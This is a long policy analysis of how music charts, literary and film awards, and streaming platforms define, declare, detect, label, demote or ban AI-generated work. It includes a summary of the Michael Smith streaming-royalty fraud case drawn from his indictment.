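Song of the year has no entry form in the draft conditions that ARIA (2026) sent to its members for consultation. The nominees are the ten best-selling singles on the association's chart, so a clause about recordings "submitted for entry" might not apply to them. The link between chart and award eligibility partly closes this gap.

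The draft also requires artists to be human, which would exclude a fictional singer like Jacub regardless of what his makers had done. ARIA can take back an award if the entry was misleading. Its eligibility decisions are final and it will not correspond about them, so entrants cannot appeal as they can under its chart rules.

Smaller prizes have set similar minimums. In the Philippines, the F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award requires "predominantly human authorship", according to The Varsitarian's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy* (2026). "Predominantly" suggests more than half, which is stricter than the Grammys' minimum but much looser than the Nebulas'.

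### The Oscars' separate rules for actors and writers

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences leaves most decisions about AI to its voters. Its 2025 clause, in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, says that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and that voters should consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship". UNB's *Oscars body sets AI rules, expands international film eligibility for 2027 awards* reports that this approach continues. The two parts of the clause are hard to reconcile. If AI did much of the creative work on a film, a voter who follows the second part will think less of the people who made it, so using AI will have harmed the film's chances.

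In May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences added firmer conditions for acting and screenwriting. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role must appear in the film's legal billing and be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can ask for more information about any film's use of generative AI and its human authorship.

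The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the production company Particle6. In March, an Instagram post in the character's name talked about going to the Oscars, according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the film's producers, who usually have call sheets, contracts and hours of footage to show that a person acted.

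The rule is harder to apply to a human performance that software has changed. Binns and Thomas (2026) trace the new conditions to specific controversies, including AI changes to voices in *The Brutalist* and voice cloning in *Emilia Pérez*. Software adjusted some of Adrien Brody's Hungarian pronunciation in *The Brutalist*, for which he won the Oscar for best actor. He would probably still be eligible, since he performed the role. If a film replaced every line of an actor's dialogue with a cloned voice, the actor's eligibility would be much less certain.

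"Human-authored" could mean that people wrote the whole screenplay or most of it. The first reading would disqualify a script for one joke written by a chatbot, while the second would give the writing Oscars a minimum for human contribution much like the Grammys'. A screenwriter has to guess which reading the Academy will choose, and a short list of examples like ARIA's would help.

The Academy is protecting actors and writers because particular awards honour their work, the same approach it took with its motion capture rule for animation. Cinematographers, composers and designers have no such protection and must rely on voters to notice AI use.

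Voters can use their discretion only if they know how a work was made. In 2023 a Chinese science fiction contest gave a second prize to a story called "The Land of Machine Memories". Yu explains that AI had generated its title, text and illustrations over 66 rounds of prompting, and that the organiser had hidden the experiment from the judges. Eighteen stories shared second prize and about 90 of 200 entries won something, so the award is weak evidence that the story was good. But it shows that an AI-written story can win a prize when the judges aren't told that AI wrote it.

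### Three AI-assisted winners at the Hoshi prize

The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, named after a Japanese writer known for very short science fiction, allows entrants to use AI. For its thirteenth round, in 2026, it received 2,107 entries. The organisers counted 491 of them, about 23%, as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

These figures are weak evidence that AI gives writers an advantage. Four stories drawn at random from a pool in which 23% were AI-assisted would include three or more AI-assisted stories only about 4% of the time. But four winners are a very small sample, the general division may have had a higher share of AI-assisted stories than the contest as a whole, and some entrants may have used AI without saying so.

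The bigger difficulty is that "partly AI-created" covers such different ways of working. Yu's account of the three winners runs as follows:

- Shamizui, who won the grand prix for "Genome Tower", apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease.
- En Shijima said that writing "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd." with AI felt more like "choosing" than writing.
- Rino Takinouchi began "Erinnerung" with material from ChatGPT, then corrected its pronouns and broken logic, changed the ending and added passages on gene editing.

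The Nebulas would disqualify all three. A rule requiring a minimum of human authorship would clearly admit Shamizui and probably Takinouchi, while Shijima's case would depend on whether choosing between an AI's suggestions counts as authorship. Reporting only that three of four winners used AI hides these differences. Toh Katagiri's prizewinning 2025 story is even harder to classify. The organisers classed it as AI-assisted without explaining why, but another finalist recalled Katagiri saying that every sentence was Katagiri's own.

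An award that is open to AI-assisted work therefore needs entrants to describe how they used AI. A yes-or-no box would give the same label to a writer who used AI to invent the name of a disease and one who used it to generate a first draft. A contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which accepted human, machine and hybrid stories, handled this better by requiring all entrants to document their process, including those who used no AI.

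Disclosure rules are also spreading in advertising and design, where clients already expect agencies to use AI. AADC (2026), which runs awards in South Australia, made AI-assisted work formally eligible in June and introduced a disclosure process. From the 2027 awards, D&AD's *Integrity Policy* requires a senior person at each agency to sign a card confirming, among other things, that the entry fully discloses any AI use. The organiser can then hold that person responsible, which is useful when dozens of people worked on a campaign.

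### When AI is compulsory

A few contests now reserve a place for AI work. Three French technology entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal in October 2026 for unpublished fiction in French "co-written with an artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). It launched without a jury or announced prize money. Entrants must explain which model and prompts they used, according to The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026).

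A contest like this still has to check where a work came from, to confirm that AI generated it. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo, its head hidden as it scratched itself, in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It won a jury prize and the public vote before he revealed that he had taken it with a camera. The organisers were right to disqualify it, because a real photograph was as ineligible in that category as a generated one would have been in the others.

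Astray wanted to show that nature could still beat AI. Others might enter human-made work in an AI category because new categories often have fewer good competitors. The Prix Pascal asks entrants for their prompts, which is a reasonable precaution, although a novelist could write the book first and invent the prompts afterwards.

### The same works under different thresholds

The table below compares the cases under three of the thresholds. The total ban covers generative AI at any stage and in any part of the published work. The minor-use allowance permits correction and technical processing but no generated material anywhere in the entry. The human-authorship minimum works like the Grammys' rule and applies only to the craft that the award honours.

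| Case | Total ban | Minor-use allowance | Human-authorship minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudan's novel, for fiction | Ineligible | Ineligible if ChatGPT's sentences remain | Eligible |
| The New Zealand books, for fiction | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible |
| *Clair Obscur*, for best game | Ineligible | Eligible once the textures are gone | Eligible |
| "Now and Then", for performance | Probably eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

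All four could enter an award that relied on judges' discretion or disclosure, provided that their makers were honest about the AI.

The human-authorship minimum gives the answer most people would probably expect in these cases, but they are easy ones because people plainly did most of the work. The minimum is harder to apply in cases like Shijima's, where a person made the choices and a machine did the writing, while a total ban would clearly exclude such work.

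Eligibility also depends on small differences in wording. Some rules restrict "AI", others restrict "generative AI", and the Nebula rules restrict only language models. Sandfall lost two awards over AI-generated textures, but those textures would not affect its eligibility for a Nebula for game writing, because no language model wrote anything.

### The case for a strict ban

A ban is simple. A writer entering the Bath prize only has to avoid AI, whereas one entering a contest with a "substantial" or "meaningful" test has to predict what a committee will think. A ban also saves the organiser from long arguments about whether a particular paragraph was central.

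This helps entrants who can control their tools more than it helps everyone else. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. A novelist who reads one while checking a date may have used a language model "during the writing process" and so broken the ban unintentionally, even though its wording is simple.

Supporters also value a ban for the message it sends. SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, wrote that she looked forward to a future in which human-created work is "compensated, celebrated and supported". Prize organizers have few other ways to take a side, and a clear rule may encourage writers who fear that nobody will care whether they did the work themselves. Dancey-Downs similarly argues in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the Prix Pascal sends the wrong message while publishers are cutting ties with authors accused of using AI.

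A ban can express this even if the organiser rarely catches anyone. But readers may take the shortlist as a guarantee that people wrote everything on it, when without checks the organiser has only the authors' word for that. The rule can also reward authors for hiding their use of AI. Shamizui would lose a Nebula for mentioning that AI invented one word, while an author who kept quiet about a generated chapter would keep the award.

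Sanford is right that places are limited. The Nebula ballot normally has six in each category, and a partly AI-written story takes one of them. This is a persuasive argument for disqualification when AI wrote much of the story, but a weak one when a person wrote nearly all of it, because disqualification then removes one human-written story to make room for another.

### The case for allowing some AI

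People who favour allowing some AI usually argue that it is already part of ordinary software. Film-makers use it in editing and effects, much as musicians use the studio tools that ARIA exempts. NPR reported that the Academy compared AI with sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, which its rules also had to accommodate. If nearly everyone uses some AI, a total ban mostly favours entrants who do not admit to using it.

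Word processors keep gaining features, so if an award permits whatever comes with a standard one, software companies will effectively decide how much AI help it allows. A feature that drafts whole chapters could become standard with the next update. An organiser can avoid this by permitting specific functions, such as spelling correction, instead of products, so that new features don't change what the rule allows.

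Allowing some AI use can also matter to disabled writers. Luke Stoffel's memoir won a silver medal for books about neurodivergent communities at the Independent Book Publishers Association's awards in 2026. Stoffel used ChatGPT for grammar and what he called structural scaffolding, and disclosed this in the book and his entry, according to Yu. The awards had no rule against it, but the Bath prize's ban on AI editing would have excluded him.

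One author cannot show how many disabled writers depend on such tools, and some would no doubt prefer a competition without AI. Opponents can also reply that writers have long had help from human editors and typists. But a writer who needs that help every day may not be able to afford it.

An organiser could keep a ban and grant exceptions to disabled entrants who ask, but those entrants would have to reveal a medical condition to a prize committee, and the committee would have to judge whether the condition justifies the tool. Allowing everyone to use AI for dictation, spelling and grammar would avoid both problems. It would not cover Stoffel's structural help, which is closer to what a human editor does, so the organiser would still have to decide whether a writer may use a chatbot for advice that other entrants get from an editor.

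## Choosing what a platform does with AI-generated uploads

A streaming service has more options than a chart or a prize because it can stop recommending or paying for a song without removing it. Several measures that services now use on AI-generated music resemble older measures against fake plays.

### Filters, charges and minimum play counts

Streaming services forbid artificial plays in their terms and use software to look for them. If one song suddenly gets far more plays than usual, or hundreds of accounts play the same tracks all day, a service may discount the plays, close the accounts or take down the song. This software works much like ARIA's check on sales figures.

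In 2024 Spotify also began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. Distributors deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services, and they know who paid for an upload and who collects the royalties. They are therefore better placed than Spotify to notice one person behind many artist names, and the charge gives them a reason to look. But a distributor may pass the charge on to an innocent musician whose songs a bot operator played to make the bots look like ordinary listeners.

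The same year, Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. At half a cent a play, such a track would earn less than $5 a year, and Spotify now shares that money among the tracks above the minimum. The rule reduces the incentive to upload huge numbers of tracks that hardly anyone plays, but some honest musicians also lose money. For example, a folk group with 40 songs that each get 900 plays a year would lose about $180 a year.

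### Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties on songs that almost nobody heard. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in his case, describes a scheme that ran from about 2017 to 2024:

1. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts under false names, with as many as 10,000 active at once. He chose family plans because they cost less per account, and paid with debit cards in the names of invented employees.
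2. He ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously in several browser tabs. He used private networks to hide the fact that he was running all the accounts from his home.
3. The services counted these plays with everyone else's, and the royalties reached him through distributors and rights organisations.

In October 2017 Smith worked out his likely income in an email to himself. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 accounts on streaming services, which made 1,040 bots. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 across all of them. At his estimate of half a cent a play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each bot would bring in about $95 a month, far more than its subscription cost.

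He could not direct all those plays at a few songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he told a partner in 2019. The table shows the effect of dividing the same 661,440 daily plays among more songs.

| Songs | Plays per song per day | Plays per song per year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 661,440 | 241 million |
| 1,000 | 661 | 241,000 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 24,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 2,410 |

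The income is $3,307 a day in every row, but a song with seven plays a day looks like the work of an obscure musician with a few fans. A minimum of 1,000 plays a year would have limited this tactic without ending it. Smith could have divided the plays among about 240,000 songs on one service, or about 60,000 if he had split them evenly among four services, before any song fell below the minimum.

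Smith's own catalogue was much too small for this. He tried using a music publicist's songs, then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming income, whichever was greater. The songs arrived as files with random names, and Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000 a month.

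The filters caught some of this. One distributor warned Smith about a song in March 2018 and told him in October that it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied everything and demanded proof. Losing one distributor did not stop him, because he used at least three over the years. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects some songwriting royalties in the United States, halted his payments. His representatives insisted that the songs were "human-authored".

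In March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The US Department of Justice announced in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) that a judge had sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October. Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years.

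Smith's bots reduced other musicians' royalties, although his lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. A streaming service generally sets aside a share of its revenue and divides it in proportion to plays. Suppose it has $1 million to divide in a month, and real listeners play 200 million songs. Each play earns half a cent, so a band with a million plays gets $5,000. Smith's 1,040 bots would add about 20 million plays. If the pool stays the same size, each play is worth about 0.45 cents, so the band gets $4,545 and Smith gets about $91,000. Thousands of musicians each lose a little, and none can tell from a royalty statement that anything is wrong.

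Smith had broken the rules against bots before he used any AI. AI gave him a cheap supply of songs, and a rule on AI could have helped mainly by cutting off that supply. But such a rule could not have relied on his honesty, since he was already lying about both the listeners and the music.

### Half the uploads and a small share of plays

Deezer began using a detector in January 2025 and has regularly published the results. The table combines figures from Deezer (2025), Deezer (2026), We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026), Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. June's numbers come from Deezer's July announcement.

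| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily deliveries |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Wendel reported that Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated uploads a day in October 2026. The figure of more than half of all uploads applies only to the busiest days, so the average share could be lower.

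AI-generated tracks seem to have added to other uploads without replacing them. The percentages imply that Deezer received about 90,000 other tracks a day in early 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. Both figures include any AI-generated tracks that the detector missed, and some of the growth in AI tracks may come from better detection.

Deezer estimated in both April and October 2026 that AI-generated music gets 1–3% of all plays. Its upper estimate for 2025 was that 85% of plays of such music were fake. If that rate still holds and AI-generated tracks get 2% of plays, then plays by people who chose to hear them make up only 0.3% of all plays on the service.

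AI-generated songs can make up half of uploads but such a small share of plays because the upload figure covers one day's deliveries, while plays are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of familiar songs. Most new songs by unknown people also get few listeners, however they were made. AI makes it easy to upload more songs but doesn't give people more time to listen. One person can generate a thousand three-minute songs in an afternoon, but would need about 50 hours to hear them all.

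Fraud further widens the gap between AI music's share of uploads and its share of plays, because someone who spreads out fake plays as Smith did needs a great many tracks with a few plays each. Deezer also keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations and credits its own measures for the low share of plays. That share could therefore be higher on a service that recommends AI music freely, so Deezer's numbers are a poor guide to what people would play there.

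### Labels

A label is the mildest measure, because the song keeps its place, promotion and royalties. Listeners have some need for labels. In a blind test for Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people could not tell two AI-generated songs from a human-made one. A year later, Wendel reported that 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated music.

Services differ on who applies the label. Deezer uses its own detector and had tagged more than 14 million albums by October 2026. Since March, Apple Music has relied on record companies and distributors to declare AI use. Its tags apply when AI generates a "material portion" of the artwork, recording, composition or video. Wieduwilt, in *Apple Music's new AI tagging rule affects 4 content categories*, points out that this leaves musicians to decide whether an AI drum loop counts. Apple can reject music with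 the wrong tags but had not announced specific penalties.

Spotify has two kinds of label. Its song credits show AI use only if the artist discloses it. Its "AI Persona" badge, announced in August 2026, appears on an artist's profile, in search results and in playlists. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying the badge is "not about how the music was made". Spotify accepts declarations from the people behind a profile and also checks whether the name, identity or pictures seem to come from generative AI.

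Whether an artist's persona is AI-generated is easier to check than whether a vocal is, but it doesn't show how the music was made. Jacub, the invented Swedish singer, would probably get a badge. A real person could release AI-generated songs under their own name and photograph and not get one. A guitarist who played every note but used an AI-generated face might get one, and listeners could easily think it meant the guitar playing was AI-generated.

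Labels are also common outside music. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic videos made or altered with AI. Valve, which owns the computer games shop Steam, began asking developers about generative AI in January 2024 and shows buyers much of what they answer. Steam customers read the disclosure before paying, which makes it more useful than a credit several taps away in a music app.

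### Recommendations and verification

Leaving a song out of recommendations makes it harder to discover, but people who already like it can still play it. Deezer removes tracks it detects as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and staff-compiled playlists. It also plans to add a switch for hiding them from search results, in response to its 2025 survey, in which 45% of streaming users asked for one.

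Spotify also excludes music by artists with its new "AI Persona" badge from recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) reports that it had kept 50 million tracks out of recommendations by October. That total is not directly comparable with Deezer's 42 million, because Spotify's badge is based on the artist's identity rather than the sound, which Deezer uses for its tag.

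Demoting AI-generated music helps musicians more than labeling it does, because a place on a popular playlist can bring an unknown band its first audience. It also fits a platform's role, since services have always chosen what to promote and nobody has a right to be on a playlist. But a human band that a detector has wrongly flagged may lose listeners without knowing why. A service that demotes music should also label it, so that the band can see the flag and complain.

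Labeling Smith's songs or demoting them in recommendations would not have reduced his royalties, because his bot accounts played them directly. These measures work better against people who hope to attract real listeners with large numbers of AI-generated songs.

Refusing verification has a narrower effect. Music Business Worldwide reported that when Spotify introduced a badge for verified artists in April 2026, it said profiles that seemed mainly to represent AI-generated music or AI personas were not eligible "at launch". A verified badge can help fans find the real singer among impostors, but a missing badge is weak evidence that an artist is AI-generated, because a new human musician may not have one either. The later persona badge is clearer because it identifies the AI-generated artist directly.

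### Withholding royalties

In June 2026, TIDAL set out a policy to tag tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and pay no royalties on them. Deezer withholds royalties only for fake plays, whether or not AI made the song, so an AI-generated song still earns royalties there from real plays.

The direct benefit to other musicians is small at present. If 0.3% of Deezer's plays are genuine plays of AI-generated songs, and Deezer stopped paying for those too, a band that earns $1,000 a month would gain about $3. TIDAL's approach makes more sense as a deterrent, because it removes a reason to upload the songs. The benefit would also grow if AI music became more popular. A study for CISAC, the international body for authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. That would require a much larger change in what people play, or in who gets paid, than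 Deezer's figures show so far.

Withholding payment can also hurt songwriters who had no part in the choice to use AI vocals. Josh Fawaz's cover of "Like a Prayer" had AI-generated vocals, but people wrote the song. Streaming services pay for the recording and the composition separately, so a service could stop paying for a synthetic recording and still pay the songwriters.

Exclusion from a chart does not affect these payments, a gap Barnett complained about in Australia. Smith claimed in 2024 that his songs had earned $12 million from 4 billion plays, or 0.3 cents a play. At that rate, the cover's 35 million Spotify plays would have earned about $105,000 in total for everyone with rights in the recording or the song. TIDAL's policy might not stop such payments either, because it applies to fully AI-generated tracks, and Fawaz credited AI only with the vocals and drums.

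YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising income with creators, excludes mass-produced and repetitive videos, whether or not they were made with AI. YouTube renamed this rule its "inauthentic content" policy in July 2025. A person who spends a month on one AI-generated film can still earn money, but a channel that publishes the same slideshow under a hundred different titles cannot, even if a human reads the script. The rule works well against mass uploads, but it doesn't protect musicians from a single excellent AI-generated competitor.

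### Limiting uploads

In September 2023 Amazon limited people who self-publish on Kindle to three new titles a day. No novelist writes that fast, so the limit doesn't restrict ordinary authors. It still allows more than 1,000 books a year from one account, which suggests Amazon was trying to stop only the most prolific uploaders.

The same limit of three a day, applied to songs, would have been a nuisance to Smith. One account could upload about 90 songs a month, so he would have needed about 111 accounts for the 10,000 songs his supplier could deliver. But he had already opened thousands of listener accounts under false names. An upload limit therefore depends on checking uploaders' identities, and in music that job falls mostly to distributors.

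*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, went further. Its editor, Neil Clarke, closed it to submissions in February 2023 after about 500 machine-written stories arrived in less than three weeks. The magazine pays for stories and charges nothing to submit them, so people could send in chatbot output at no risk. Closing stopped these submissions but also shut out honest writers until the magazine reopened the following month. Mass submissions strain a magazine sooner than a streaming service because an editor has to look at each story, whereas Deezer's staff don't have to listen to 90,000 songs a day.

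In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete fully AI-generated tracks that had gone unplayed for at least six months or that someone had promoted with fake plays, PCWPlus reported. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) described the same plan. Deleting songs that nobody plays harms no listener, but the rule is easy to avoid, since a single play every few months might be enough to keep a track, and a bot can supply one. In October Deezer still said that broader removal needed "careful consideration".

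### Bans

Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell music directly to fans, banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" in January 2026. It also prohibits using AI to impersonate artists or copy their styles. According to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* (2026), Bandcamp encourages users to report suspicious music and will remove music it suspects is AI-generated.

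Bandcamp's ban protects its reputation as a place to support human musicians, which its customers plausibly care about more than people who stream playlists in the background do. The ban has little to do with protecting a royalty pool, because a fan who buys an AI-generated album on Bandcamp pays its seller without making other musicians' existing sales less valuable. Enforcement is the weak point, since a real musician may lose their shop on suspicion alone, and users could file reports to attack a rival or an unfamiliar style.

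Other companies ban only some AI-generated music. Qobuz, a high-fidelity service, said in February that it would tag AI-generated tracks and remove those that impersonate artists or manipulate plays. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had deleted more than 75 million "spammy" tracks over the previous year, which is not a count of AI-generated songs. Houghton dates those deletions to 2026, but Spotify had already announced them in 2025.

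A distributor's ban can reach further than a streaming service's. In April 2026 Believe and TuneCore, its distributor for independent musicians, said they were automatically blocking tracks made even partly with unlicensed AI generators, which they called "pirate studios". A blocked song can't reach Spotify, Apple Music or any other service through TuneCore, though its maker can try another distributor. The policy is also harsher on a singer who adds a backing vocal made with an unlicensed generator than on someone who generates a whole song with a licensed one.

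### The measures and the four aims

The table compares how the measures affect musicians' livelihoods, honest information and copyright in training data, and how well they prevent fraud and floods of uploads. It assumes the platform can correctly identify AI-generated music.

| Measure | Livelihoods | Information | Copyright | Fraud and floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Helps if listeners avoid AI music | Direct help | Little | Little |
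| No recommendations | Keeps promotion for human musicians | None without a label | Little | Deters floods aimed at real listeners |
| No verification | Little | Some help against impostors | None | Little |
| No royalties | Small gain now, more if AI music grows | None | Some deterrent | Removes the reward for AI tracks |
| Upload limit | Little | None | None | Slows floods if the platform checks identities |
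| Ban | Removes direct competition | Strong if reliable | Strong if it targets unlicensed tools | Stops AI floods, but not bots that play human songs |

Platform policies do the least to protect copyright because most consider whether AI made the music, not which AI made it. Deezer tags a fully generated song the same way whether or not the generator had a licence. TuneCore's block is the exception because it depends on the tool used, but it requires TuneCore to judge which tools are acceptable, a question the record companies have not settled.

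A platform could fight fraud without identifying AI by paying each subscriber's money only to the artists that subscriber plays. A bot account could then never bring in more than its own subscription, so Smith could not have earned $95 a month from each account. The change would also move money between honest musicians, from those whose fans play music all day to those whose fans play less.

A mistake harms a musician more as the measures become harsher. A service can quickly correct a false label, but it can't restore the playlist exposure a band missed when its album was new, and a removed song may lose listeners who never return. Deezer's current policy partly accounts for this. It labels and demotes a track based on the detector's result, but deletes it only if it also has fake plays or no recent plays. A real band that was wrongly flagged would lose recommendations, but its songs would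 stay on the service as long as people kept playing them.

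## Asking creators to declare AI use and prove how a work was made

Most charts, awards and platforms start by asking the people who submit a work whether they used AI. Asking takes little effort, and an honest musician can answer more accurately than any detector. But the answer may pass through several companies before it reaches a chart, and none of them was present when the musician made the recording.

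### ARIA's declaration

In its guidance for musicians, ARIA answers the question of how it will know that a recording is AI-generated with three words: "You tell us." A release now goes through these steps:

1. A record company asks ARIA to include the release in its chart survey and answers a question about generative AI. Independent artists can do this themselves on ARIA's website.
2. ARIA checks that the form is complete. It does not consider incomplete forms, so nobody can get a song into the charts by skipping the question.
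3. ARIA works from the answer. It goes back to the rights holder for more information only when there is a "credible concern" about the recording.
4. ARIA explains the concern and lets the rights holder respond with evidence before it decides.

ARIA does not define what counts as a credible concern. Other producers complained publicly about Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" because it was a hit, but a false answer about a song that spends one week near the bottom of the chart might never attract a complaint. The procedure therefore works best for songs high on the chart.

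The code requires record companies to act honestly, take "reasonable care" that what they tell ARIA is accurate, and answer its questions promptly, including questions it asks to audit compliance. ARIA could therefore check a random sample of declarations without waiting for complaints, although its guidance mentions only concerns about particular recordings.

A false answer can also affect a company's other songs. If ARIA's chart committee finds a breach of the code, it can suspend the company's survey requests until the company reports how it will prevent another. After serious or repeated breaches, it can exclude the company from the charts. A label with 20 acts therefore has much more to lose than a producer who releases one song alone.

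If a label took reasonable care but did not know a credit was false, as Arista said of Milli Vanilli, its recording could be disqualified without further penalty to the label.

ARIA is stricter about who makes declarations for gold and platinum records, requiring a company's principal financial officer to certify the sales total. For AI use, a signature from the record's producer would be more useful, because the producer was probably in the studio.

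### From the upload form to the listener

Most musicians reach streaming services through a distributor, which collects the recordings and credits on its own upload form. The distributor then sends them on in a standard format set by DDEX, a body that sets rules for how music companies exchange data. DDEX has updated this format so that labels and distributors can report AI use. According to the blog of InterSpace Distribution, a music distributor, the update dates from September 2025 and has separate fields for elements such as vocals, instrumentation, composition and post-production.

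DDEX describes the update more modestly, as a way to signal the amount of AI involved "at, for now, a very simple level". A chart compiler such as ARIA mainly needs to know whether AI sang the lead or only the harmonies. Even separate fields would not show this, because an entry for AI-generated vocals could mean either.

Spotify helped develop the standard and promised in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* to display any AI credits that labels and distributors submit. We Rave You (2026) reported that the credits appeared in a test version on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor to support them. Musicians can't add the information on Spotify directly, and InterSpace Distribution (2026) warns that the AI fields arrive blank if the distributor leaves them out.

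A blank AI disclosure field could mean that the musician used no AI, chose not to say or never saw the question. A 404 Media reporter who reviewed dozens of tracks for a story about AI music on Spotify found no AI disclosure on any of them. The tracks were not a random sample, but the result suggests that listeners should not take a missing disclosure as a sign of human work.

Apple's rules contain the same ambiguity. Its AI tags are optional, and its delivery instructions state, "If omitted, none is assumed" (Apple, 2026). A distributor that never asked its musicians about AI therefore sends Apple the same information as one whose musicians all said they hadn't used it.

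Apple apparently meant the tags to be optional only temporarily. When it introduced them in March, it planned to require them later for new deliveries, according to Chorus.fm's *Apple Music Introducing AI Transparency Tags*. The October instructions still list them as optional, while performers' and songwriters' credits are compulsory. Apple also gives labels a financial reason to complete the songwriting credits by warning that incomplete ones may delay royalties, but it gives no such warning about the AI tags.

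In October Apple added a tag for artists whose public image centres on an invented person who looks real enough to fool people. The tag applies whether or not AI made the music. Jacub's makers could avoid it by presenting him as a cartoon.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, requires people who register a work online to tick a box confirming that AI did not create it alone (*Why do I have to confirm during the work declaration process that …*). Someone with a wholly AI-generated song would have to make a false statement to register it, whereas on Apple Music they would only have to leave out a tag. A false statement is harder to excuse as an oversight than a missing tag, but it is no easier to detect.

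These forms also ask about different things. Suppose a singer performs a song over AI backing vocals, and a chatbot wrote the second verse.

| Where the singer declares it | What the singer has to report | Likely honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's chart survey | Use of generative AI | Yes, though the song can still be eligible |
| Apple Music | Any "material portion" that AI generated | Composition, and perhaps the recording |
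| Spotify's credits | Which elements involved AI | Vocals and lyrics |
| GEMA | That AI did not create the work alone | Confirmed |

All four answers are true, but only Spotify's identifies both uses of AI clearly. The law firm Venable (2026) warns that if each service invents its own labels, the same disclosure could mean different things on different services. A chart compiler should therefore ask its own question, as ARIA does, instead of reusing an answer a musician gave elsewhere.

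The person who makes the declaration may still not be the musician. InterSpace Distribution's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026) advises artists to check whether their distributor fills in the AI field automatically. It also warns that anyone who gets the declaration wrong will have to start again from zero, which seems too pessimistic. Only a re-recorded song has to start again, and ARIA lets suppliers amend survey information, though the change affects only later charts.

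### How many people answer honestly

The most widely reported figure on honesty comes from SubmitHub, a service through which musicians send songs to playlist curators and influencers. News reports in August 2026 said 31% of artists had denied using AI when SubmitHub's software found it in their music. The reports differ on what the figure measures:

- MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* applies it to artists whose flagged music came out this year.
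- InterSpace Distribution's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use* (2026) dates it to July.
- Ultimate Classic Rock presents it as a share of songs rather than artists.

When announcing a new policy, SubmitHub (2026) claimed that "nearly 1 in 3 AI creators conceal their use of AI".

The 31% figure covers only SubmitHub's customers, because the company can compare a scan with an artist's own answer only when the artist uploads songs to its service. The only evidence that these customers had used AI was SubmitHub's detector. The figure can look more representative than it is because it appeared alongside a much larger study, in which the detector scanned more than a million songs released in July and classed 23.2% as entirely AI-generated and another 15.3% as AI material that people had modified.

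The wording of the question matters too. SubmitHub's upload form asks artists whether they "relied heavily on AI", according to its *What is your policy on AI Music?* MusicRadar reported that the 31% maintained they had not used any AI tools, which is a much stronger denial than answering no to SubmitHub's question. The singer with AI backing vocals could honestly answer no to that question. If the detector then flagged the song, SubmitHub would count the singer among those who concealed AI use.

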